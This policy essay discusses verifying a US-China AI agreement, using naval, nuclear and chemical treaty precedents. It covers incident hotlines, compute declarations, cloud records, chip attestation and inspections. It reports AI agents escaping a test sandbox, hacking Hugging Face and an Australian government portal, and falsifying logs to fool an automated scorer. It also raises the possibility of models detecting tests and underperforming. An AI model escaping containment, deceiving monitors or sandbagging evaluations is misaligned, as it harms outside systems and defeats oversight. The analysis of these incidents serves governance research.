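In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers and smaller warships. An agreement would have meant fewer orders for US shipbuilders. Three of them (Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding) hired William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, to attend as their observer. He mixed with the naval experts and stirred up suspicion of Britain. The conference ended after six weeks without an agreement.

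The public learned the details because Shearer sued the shipbuilders in 1929 for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *National Affairs*, he said he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference. The Senate opened an inquiry that September.

The United Press Association's *Big Navies* reported that the president of New York Shipbuilding testified that the companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. He also said US shipbuilders had spent $143,000 trying to get Congress to pass the Merchant Marine Act of 1928. That is about three times as much, so the companies seem to have cared more about help for merchant shipping than about Shearer's work in Switzerland.

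Senior executives quickly disowned Shearer. Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, called hiring him "most unwise" and said he had not known about it until many months later, according to the Australian Press Association's *Payments to Geneva Agent*. Eugene Grace, the company's president, said the hiring had violated the company's policy of staying out of naval propaganda, according to Time's *Army Navy Epic Lobby*.

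Shearer withdrew his boast when he testified to the senators. He said that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no US delegate had wanted it to fail, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. Neither version is very trustworthy, since he wanted to look effective when he was suing for his fee and harmless when senators were asking what he had done to earn it.

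Other witnesses thought Shearer had mattered. Drew Pearson, a reporter who had covered the conference, testified that Shearer appeared to be a real influence against good relations between Britain and the United States, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). William Bridgeman, Britain's navy minister at the time, accused him in a letter to The Times of "gross misrepresentation". *Against Britain* recounts one incident in which someone deliberately distorted Bridgeman's statement that Britain did not dispute the US claim to an equal navy.

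Historians generally think Shearer contributed little to the failure. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its long trade routes, while the US Navy wanted fewer and larger ones with heavier guns. The governments had not prepared a compromise before they met. In 1930, after much better preparation, the same three countries agreed on cruisers in London. US shipbuilders still stood to lose orders, but they could not prevent a treaty that their government now wanted.

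The shipbuilders acted out of financial interest, since naval limits would have reduced their sales of warships. They had few industrial secrets at stake, because nobody was proposing to inspect their yards. They worried about their reputation only once their payments to Shearer were public. Shearer probably did the most damage by feeding existing distrust, and he could do so partly because his listeners did not know who was paying him.

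### Inspectors in private nuclear plants

Private companies in the United States once could not own nuclear fuel. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the government sole ownership of what it called special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article on liability, explains that this covered both existing material and any produced later.

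Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 because it wanted a commercial nuclear power industry. Companies could own reactors under a federal licence, but the government kept title to the fuel, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the law. In 1957 Congress limited companies' liability for reactor accidents, a large benefit to an industry that private insurers were reluctant to cover.

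The United States legalized private ownership of nuclear fuel in August 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the new law the most significant amendment to atomic energy legislation since 1954. According to CustomsMobile, which reprints notes to the US Code, Congress added wording to assure "the Government's ability to enter into and enforce agreements" with other countries on nuclear materials and weapons. The amended text applied to material "whether owned by the Government or others". The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) also stated that the change did not diminish the government's existing powers to regulate the material.

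Private ownership did not prevent US officials from making promises about civilian fuel when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civilian material to bombs. In Japan, for example, IAEA inspectors visit reactors that private utilities run.

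International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear plants resemble financial audits. The operator keeps an account of all the nuclear material at the plant, and inspectors compare it with what they can count or measure. They use seals and cameras to detect movements of material between visits. They concentrate on quantities large enough to matter, such as the roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. An operator may still have secrets, but inspectors can do much of their work by counting fuel assemblies and don't need to learn how the company sets its prices or trains its staff.

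The United States has nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not require it to accept these inspections. President Johnson still offered in 1967 to put US civilian facilities under safeguards, partly because West German and Japanese companies feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage against US competitors. The burden on US companies was modest, since the IAEA could choose to inspect only a few plants.

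Nuclear companies had strong reasons to cooperate. They could not operate without a licence, and in the early decades they depended on the government to enrich their uranium. To sell reactors abroad, they needed agreements between governments that usually included safeguards. A company that refused inspections would have lost much of its market to protect relatively little information.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

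Chemical companies, however, gave up almost nothing. US manufacturers had already stopped making chemical weapons when they endorsed the ban, and in 1991 their industry shipped products worth $292 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from frontier models, and their investors are paying for better ones. A limit on the most capable models would therefore affect them much as a limit on cruisers affected US shipyards.

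A treaty can regulate a company's main business without forbidding it. Chemical weapons inspectors visit plants that make pesticides, medicines and plastics, and companies accept the inspections because they can go on selling those products. Nuclear power is an even better example, because a nuclear plant's whole business is making electricity from uranium, and inspectors check that uranium.

An AI agreement could work similarly. Suppose it required developers to report when AI agents escape from a test, and to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Developers would have to pay for testing and might lose some sales, but they could still sell help with software, research and office work. They would also gain some protection from each other's mistakes, since one company's disaster could bring the whole industry under suspicion, as the Rabta affair threatened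 to do for chemicals.

This reply is convincing for rules about testing, release and incidents. It is much less convincing for pacing, meaning an agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, because pacing would restrict the product that developers want to sell. The shipbuilders are the closer precedent for that. But developers that would slow down only if their competitors did too have a precedent in the chemical companies, which asked for inspections of plants outside the West.

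Even a narrow rule may be harder to write for AI. A chemical company can sell thiodiglycol to an ink maker and refuse to sell it to an arms programme. An AI developer can screen its customers too if it keeps its models closed, but not if it publishes the weights. The dangerous ability may also be part of what legitimate customers pay for, since a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can find the same flaws for a thief.

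AI developers' concerns about secrecy are closer to those of drug companies than to those of the chemical or nuclear industries. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, much as anyone who takes a culture may have the organism that makes a drug. Chemical and nuclear inspectors avoid seeing many secrets by counting tonnes or fuel assemblies. Proposals to inspect AI data centres also rely on counting, usually of chips or computing power. If inspectors can't learn enough from those counts about what a model can do, they will ask to see more, and developers will have the same reason to resist that drug companies had.

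Countable limits also go out of date. The OPCW's director-general warned in 2025 that scientific progress now makes it possible to produce toxic chemicals that his inspectors do not verify. The chemical weapons ban still covers them, because it applies to any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections follow the lists and thresholds. An AI agreement that relied only on the amount of computing power would have the same gap once developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less.

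Chemical companies wanted their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because countries outside it faced trade restrictions. The United States and China have so far created no comparable benefit for developers whose governments reach an AI agreement. Unless they do, a developer may prefer no agreement to one that requires inspections.

These cases mostly show how US companies dealt with the US government. They are a poorer guide to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which could not openly campaign against a treaty that Xi had decided to sign. Chinese developers could still resist privately by telling officials that a proposed test was impractical or that a foreign inspector would learn too much.

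The chemical talks also had plenty of time. Nineteen years passed between the US trade association's first support for a ban and the convention taking effect, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. But trial inspections could start before the treaty was finished. Australia had reported on one by 1986, six years before the final text.

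## How would one government know what the other's companies are doing?

A government needs early warning when software from a rival's AI companies causes an accident abroad, so that it doesn't treat the accident as an attack. If the rival has promised to restrain those companies, the government also needs a way to verify that they are complying. The companies hold most of the information needed for both.

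### Two intrusions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a test environment it believed was sealed. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in AND Magazine's *Part 2*, the models found a flaw in an internal software service and reached the internet through it. They collected exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and broke into the platform between July 11 and 13. They ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An unreleased research prototype called IM1 did most of the hacking.

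Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and found on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were responsible. It announced this on July 21.

The other case was much slower. On June 18 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, which was 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the intrusion and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out.

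OpenAI and other companies have since disclosed further breakouts. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform, Chinese officials would have known from July 16 to July 20 that somebody was attacking it, but US officials would not have known that the attacker was American. Christopher LaRoche, whose November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns about mistaking such an accident for an attack, thinks that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times. But if China had called during those four days, US officials could truthfully have said only that they didn't know, and a government that was behind the attack would have given the same answer.

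The incident channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. Chinese officials could send the times of an attack and the network addresses it came from, and US officials could ask every large developer to search its logs. The US government might be able to compel the developers to answer under the Defense Production Act. Even a reply such as "three companies have checked and two are still looking" would be more reassuring than a flat denial.

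### Companies have to tell their own governments first

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. Some of these domestic rules already exist.

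| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state | In force from January 2027 |
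| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | A voluntary code, which spells out a binding duty to report "without undue delay" |
| China's measures on cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | In force since November 2025 |

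These deadlines are useful for judging how quickly OpenAI reported incidents, even where they didn't legally apply. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after identifying its agents, which would have met every deadline except the Chinese ones. In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the government concerned, longer than New York's 72 hours or the EU's five days. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the intrusion on August 26 or later.

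However, all of these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or concludes that one has occurred. More than half of the 84-day delay in the Australian case passed before OpenAI knew anything, so a shorter deadline would not have reduced that part. Requiring developers to record every outside connection their agents make, and to review the records daily, would probably help more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

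The definitions leave gaps too. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents falsified logs, but METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that investigated the attack, found that this deception was aimed at an automated scorer rather than at people, according to AND Magazine. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the incident to California.

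The European duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not cover an in-house prototype like IM1. Chinese regulators wrote their measures mainly for organisations whose own networks suffer an incident. A Chinese version of Hugging Face would clearly have to report a break-in, but a Chinese lab whose agents had broken into a US website might not.

A report that reaches an official may still not reach the other government. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. In November President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report incidents, but IBTimes UK reports that the administration has not announced any requirement. According to the same article, a 2015 law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats is due to lapse in early December.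 Without this protection, a company's lawyers would have one more reason to advise silence. For now, a warning might go from a developer to Sacramento, then to Washington, then to Beijing, but the law requires only the first step.

China's rules require faster initial reporting. A provincial regulator that learns of a major cybersecurity incident has to tell the national regulator within an hour. Delay is likely to come afterwards, when Chinese leaders decide what to tell the United States.

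### Which incidents justify a call?

In September Treasury Secretary Bessent described the US proposal as a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). That description could cover many kinds of incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested a lower threshold, under which an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would count.

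Both of the 2026 intrusions would meet Triolo's test. The Hugging Face attack would probably fail Chan's, since OpenAI said it had not affected customer data or interrupted the service. Triolo's test addresses LaRoche's worry better, because a government can mistake a harmless intrusion for the first stage of an attack. Its weakness is that officials would soon stop reading the notices if they received one every time an agent entered the wrong website.

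The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In their 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. This wording has two advantages for AI: the duty to notify depends on the danger of a misunderstanding rather than the damage done, and a government doesn't have to know the cause of an incident before reporting it. An AI version might cover any unexplained intrusion, apparently by an AI agent, into the other country's government, military, power or financial systems.

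The 1971 agreement also required the country whose weapon was involved to make every effort to render it harmless. A government can't do this directly when a private company is running the agents. US officials would have to call OpenAI, and they would need to know in advance which engineer could shut the agents down at any hour.

A channel for unexplained incidents will also carry false alarms. In November, outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, though he was 98 percent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigators have found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK. If a Chinese minister had said something similar about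 US software during a crisis, a short call to Washington would have been an easy way to reduce tensions.

### Will anyone answer?

Hotlines have a mixed record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by handing them to a telegraph messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) retells the ambassador's later recollection that he prayed the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The two countries set up a direct line the following year, and their leaders used it in several later crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967.

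The United States and China opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a military hotline in 2008. In 2020, US defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the senior US officer, reportedly used the military hotline to tell his counterpart that none was coming. But when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take US calls about it. Ruhl adds that most such calls are classified, and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline.

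Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the silence in 2023 reflects how the Chinese system works. Junior officers can't take the initiative, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes both her and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. If Freeman is right about the delays, Jiang's hotline would be too slow to prevent that retaliation.

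Leaders could reduce this delay by approving some messages in advance. A duty officer might then be free to confirm that a warning had arrived, or to say that the government had not ordered the activity or that an investigation was under way. Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Engineers exchanging network addresses would also have less to fear from their superiors than an officer discussing a spy balloon. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should still reach both leaders quickly.

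It is not obvious which offices should handle calls between the two governments. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington, responsibility is split among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The trade teams run the current AI dialogue. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments have also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications. An escaped commercial agent in a Chinese military network could plausibly fall to any of these offices, so the governments should decide beforehand who calls whom.

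Earlier in 2026 the US military launched aircraft with armed personnel to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, because an AI-generated report suggested it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. The AI had made this up, and officials realised just in time. Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, thinks a hotline could stop an incident like this from leading to war. He is much less hopeful about an AI system that goes rogue and copies itself onto servers around the world. A warning would give the other country some time to protect its banks, but somebody would still have to shut down the servers, and private companies own most of them.

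Companies also have reasons to limit what a warning contains. If OpenAI explained in detail how its agents had escaped, it might reveal its testing methods and an unfixed software flaw. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, advised US negotiators to think hard about what they could expect to learn in exchange for anything they revealed. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the US reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

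A first warning could reveal only the time of the activity, the networks affected, whether it is continuing and whether any government ordered it. The technical explanation could follow weeks later, after the company has repaired the flaw.

### Declaring large training runs

Verification has to work even when a company or its government wants to hide something, unlike an incident channel, which works only when the side at fault is willing to talk.

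The simplest starting point is a declaration. Ruhl suggests that an AI incidents agreement could require each country to notify the other of major training runs, much as the 1971 agreement required warnings of some missile launches. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. That number depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their capacity is in use and for how long:

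operations = chips × peak speed × share of capacity in use × seconds

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as its main reporting threshold. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a developer using 100,000 of these chips at 40 percent of capacity would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The EU's AI Act already requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations. No agreement requires the United States or China to give the other similar information.

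Developers will be reluctant to supply these figures, because the size and date of a training run would show competitors how much a company is spending and when to expect its next model. Cryptography offers a partial solution. A company could write a full description of its run and publish only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the document by a standard formula. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but changing a single word would produce a different hash. If inspectors later had a reason to ask, the company would show them the document, and they could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since the run. Hashes are already widely used, but using them in an AI treaty is only a proposal.

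A hash proves that a company has not changed its records, but the records may have been false from the beginning. A company could also split one large training run into several smaller ones and declare none of them. Inspectors would therefore need evidence other than the developer's own records.

### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that these providers act as record keepers and verifiers for governments. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, so they can be useful without reading customers' data.

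Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its provider's records show that it rented 100,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 percent of capacity, those chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the declared amount. The developer may have used the other chips to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, so the gap wouldn't prove that it lied, but inspectors would know what to ask about.

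A government may find it hard to tell from billing records alone whether the other's companies are training AI models or serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. From outside, this can look much like a model answering customers.

The records exist, but there is no system for reporting them to a rival government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The rule was still unfinished when Biden left office a year later, and it would not have covered American developers.

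Private ownership creates a consent problem because cloud companies hold records about their customers' business. A US law on stored communications generally forbids providers that serve the public from volunteering customer records to the government unless the customer consents. Cloud companies could include this consent in their standard contracts, but some customers would object, and a provider that handed over too much would risk lawsuits and lose business to one that didn't. Chinese cloud companies would also need their government's approval, because China restricts exports of data it considers important.

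Cloud records are also least useful for the largest companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so its cloud records would amount to another declaration by Google.

### Checks built into the chips

Chips could provide evidence that does not depend on either company's honesty. Two relevant functions already exist, though engineers designed neither for arms control:

- **Attestation.** Some recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed statement of which low-level software they are running. Customers use it to check that a cloud provider has not tampered with the machine.
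- **Location.** Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. One such method measures how long the chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away.

Neither function shows what a chip is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the model weights in its memory. The weights change during training but stay the same while a finished model serves customers, so a series of hashes would help distinguish training from serving. The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data and settings it used. Inspectors could then have the developer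 repeat a few short stretches of the run and check that the resulting weights matched the recorded hashes.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that at least one is from the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a million chips in the country and 10,000 in the forbidden run, *f* is 0.01, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including one. For a run on only 1,000 chips, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are. Chips in a secret data centre would never be in the sample, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

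This scheme is still a proposal, and its hardest problem is that the company being inspected has the chip on its own premises and can take it apart. Ordinary chip security mostly protects against attacks over the internet. In October 2025, US university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected processors and forge attestations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that many of the technologies it proposes still have to be built or tested against a determined cheat. It recommends several independent layers, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

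Chips that can report on their owners also raise a political problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors or kill switches. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept a monitoring function that only a US company understood, and US officials would feel the same about a Huawei chip. Both sides would have to examine the design, which would mean asking Nvidia to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to a country that is trying to replace its products.

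### Inspecting a private data centre

Some inspection doesn't require anyone's consent. Both governments can now use satellites to photograph a large data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Private researchers study such sites using commercial satellite images. These photographs help to estimate how many chips a building could hold, but they can't show whose model is running on those chips.

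Visiting inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, read the electricity meters and take the samples that Shavit's method requires. All of this is possible with existing equipment, but no treaty gives either government the right to do it in the other's country. Managed access, which lets chemical plants cover sensitive equipment, would work for counting chips but would help less in checking a training transcript, because the transcript contains the secrets.

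One proposal is to do the sensitive work on a computer that both sides have examined. The developer would load its transcript onto the machine, inside its own building. The machine would repeat parts of the run, compare the results with the recorded hashes and show inspectors only "match" or "no match". The owner would then wipe or destroy the machine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops methods for the comparison and tests them on small language models. Nobody has shown that the whole procedure works for a frontier model when the two governments distrust each other.

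A US developer could still refuse entry until the inspectors got a warrant, so its consent matters a good deal. Companies may admit some visitors and not others. In October, OpenAI told California's governor that it would support annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. It might not accept a team that included Chinese officials. Evaluators who already work inside a company might be more acceptable, if the other government trusted them.

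Somebody would also have to compensate a company whose secrets leaked. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Its confidentiality annex exempts the inspectorate from liability for leaks by its staff and provides a special commission for disputes between the organisation and member states. A chemical company might accept the risk of losing one recipe, but a copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth billions of dollars. No inspectorate could afford to compensate OpenAI for that loss, and a lawsuit against Chinese inspectors would probably fail because officials on treaty missions usually have immunity. The US government could instead promise to compensate its own companies. This would cost nothing unless a leak occurred, and it would give US officials a strong reason to supervise the visit carefully.

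Counting chips and repeating training runs would help to verify a limit on size. A promise about what models can do, such as a ban on releasing any model that helps people make pathogens, needs a different check. Inspectors could give the developer a set of test questions and see only the final score, so that neither side learned much about the other's methods. They could also compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the one customers were using, to check that the developer had not substituted a safer model for the test. But the model might still have detected the test and performed below its ability.

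## What part could companies play in the talks?

Governments would need access to developers' records, buildings and staff to check compliance with an AI agreement. They could settle the terms alone and then impose the checks, or they could involve companies while negotiating the terms. A company's role could range from giving evidence to signing the agreement.

### Witnesses at the Security Council

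Companies could act as witnesses, telling governments what they know and leaving the decision to them. AI companies first did this at the UN Security Council in July 2023, during its first formal meeting on AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the meeting. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed the Council in December 2024.

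France called another meeting for September 23, 2026, and this time three chief executives spoke. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, as the first speaker, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, both by video.

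Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports his view that companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

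Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems so that states could check each other's commitments. He wanted countries to have common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify each other of incidents that matter to global security.

Delangue spoke to the Council after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform of his company, Hugging Face, in July. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also said that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable US tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

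The governments gave quite different answers:

- **United States.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote him. He thought the Council should help countries to share good practice and build their own expertise.
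- **China.** Ambassador Fu Cong called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for giving development and security equal weight.
- **Britain.** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He wanted rigorous testing and a single set of global standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
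- **France.** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI to the atom and said that the international community must now regulate it.

The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

The executives do not seem to have changed the US government's position. When the heads of two leading US developers asked the Council for international rules in 2026, Kratsios gave much the same answer as he had a year earlier, when the outside speakers were academics. He had said then that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. OpenAI had also urged the United States on September 21 to lead an international effort on common standards, according to Báo Gia Lai's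 *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế*.

The testimony was more useful to governments that already wanted rules. Miliband could argue that the technology's makers had said they couldn't be left to prevent a disaster on their own, and he could publicly remind them of their promise to let governments see what they were doing. Putnam found something similar about the Bonn summit, where outside pressure helped people who already favoured a policy.

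A Council briefing is a poor way to test a company's claims, because speakers read prepared statements and governments reply with their own. On the day Altman asked for rapid incident reporting, Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. A parliamentary committee would have asked Altman why his company had been so slow to tell Australia.

Chinese companies also seem to have been absent. DeepSeek was due to speak and Moonshot AI had been invited, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported that Chinese experts welcomed the invitations as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role. But the French list of speakers included no Chinese company, and neither did the account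 of the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which is very unlikely to have left out a speech by DeepSeek. The Council therefore heard about the dangers of frontier AI almost entirely from US companies. Their Chinese competitors have rarely discussed loss of control in public.

### Guests at the summits

Executives travelled with Trump to Beijing in May 2026. In September, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman joined Trump and Xi for dinner at the White House, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman all run companies that train advanced models, but on neither occasion did their companies become parties to what the governments agreed.

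A dinner can still be useful, because a Chinese leader may hear directly from a developer what worries its engineers. But there is no public record of what the guests said. They may also want other things from the host or the visitor. Musk's carmaker, Tesla, for example, has a large factory in Shanghai. The president also chooses the guests, so he can leave out a company he is quarrelling with, even if its models are the ones that most worry China.

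### Advisers inside a delegation

Advisers have more influence than witnesses because they are present when the terms change. The State Department regularly puts company employees on US delegations to the World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments revise the binding treaty that divides radio frequencies among phone networks, satellites and other users. The engineers among these employees know which frequencies would interfere with each other.

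Congress recognised that private delegates can have a conflict of interest. A 1982 law allows a private member of a telecommunications delegation to speak for the United States despite the usual ethics laws, but only if the State Department certifies that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified. In talks on frontier AI, private members would often be better qualified than any government employee on the delegation.

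An adviser from OpenAI could warn US negotiators that a limit China had just proposed would cover a model already in use. But the adviser would also learn the US negotiating position, and perhaps what US intelligence knew about DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google would object to a competitor having that information. The delegation could invite all three companies, but each would hear how the others answered questions about their own models. The delegation would probably do better to keep company advisers in a nearby room and question them separately.

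British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has consulted developers less formally. On November 28, 2026, he called Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were and what governments should do. Two days later he warned Parliament that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this judgment to his talks with lab leaders and with the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Officials can use a developer's advice only if they have a body like the Institute to check it.

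### Private meetings with Chinese experts

Companies can speak more freely when no government has to answer for what they say. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had held confidential talks in Geneva in July and October 2023 with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and the US, British and Chinese governments reportedly knew about them.

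The participants discussed risks and safety research but announced no agreement. The meetings were formally Track 2, though the Chinese side was closer to its government than the US side was. US companies could explain what they were able to do, but university professors could not promise anything on DeepSeek's behalf, and this imbalance matters for national implementation.

Scientists have been more willing than companies to publish their conclusions. In March 2024, Bengio and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A company would find such a statement harder to sign because customers and regulators might treat it as a commitment.

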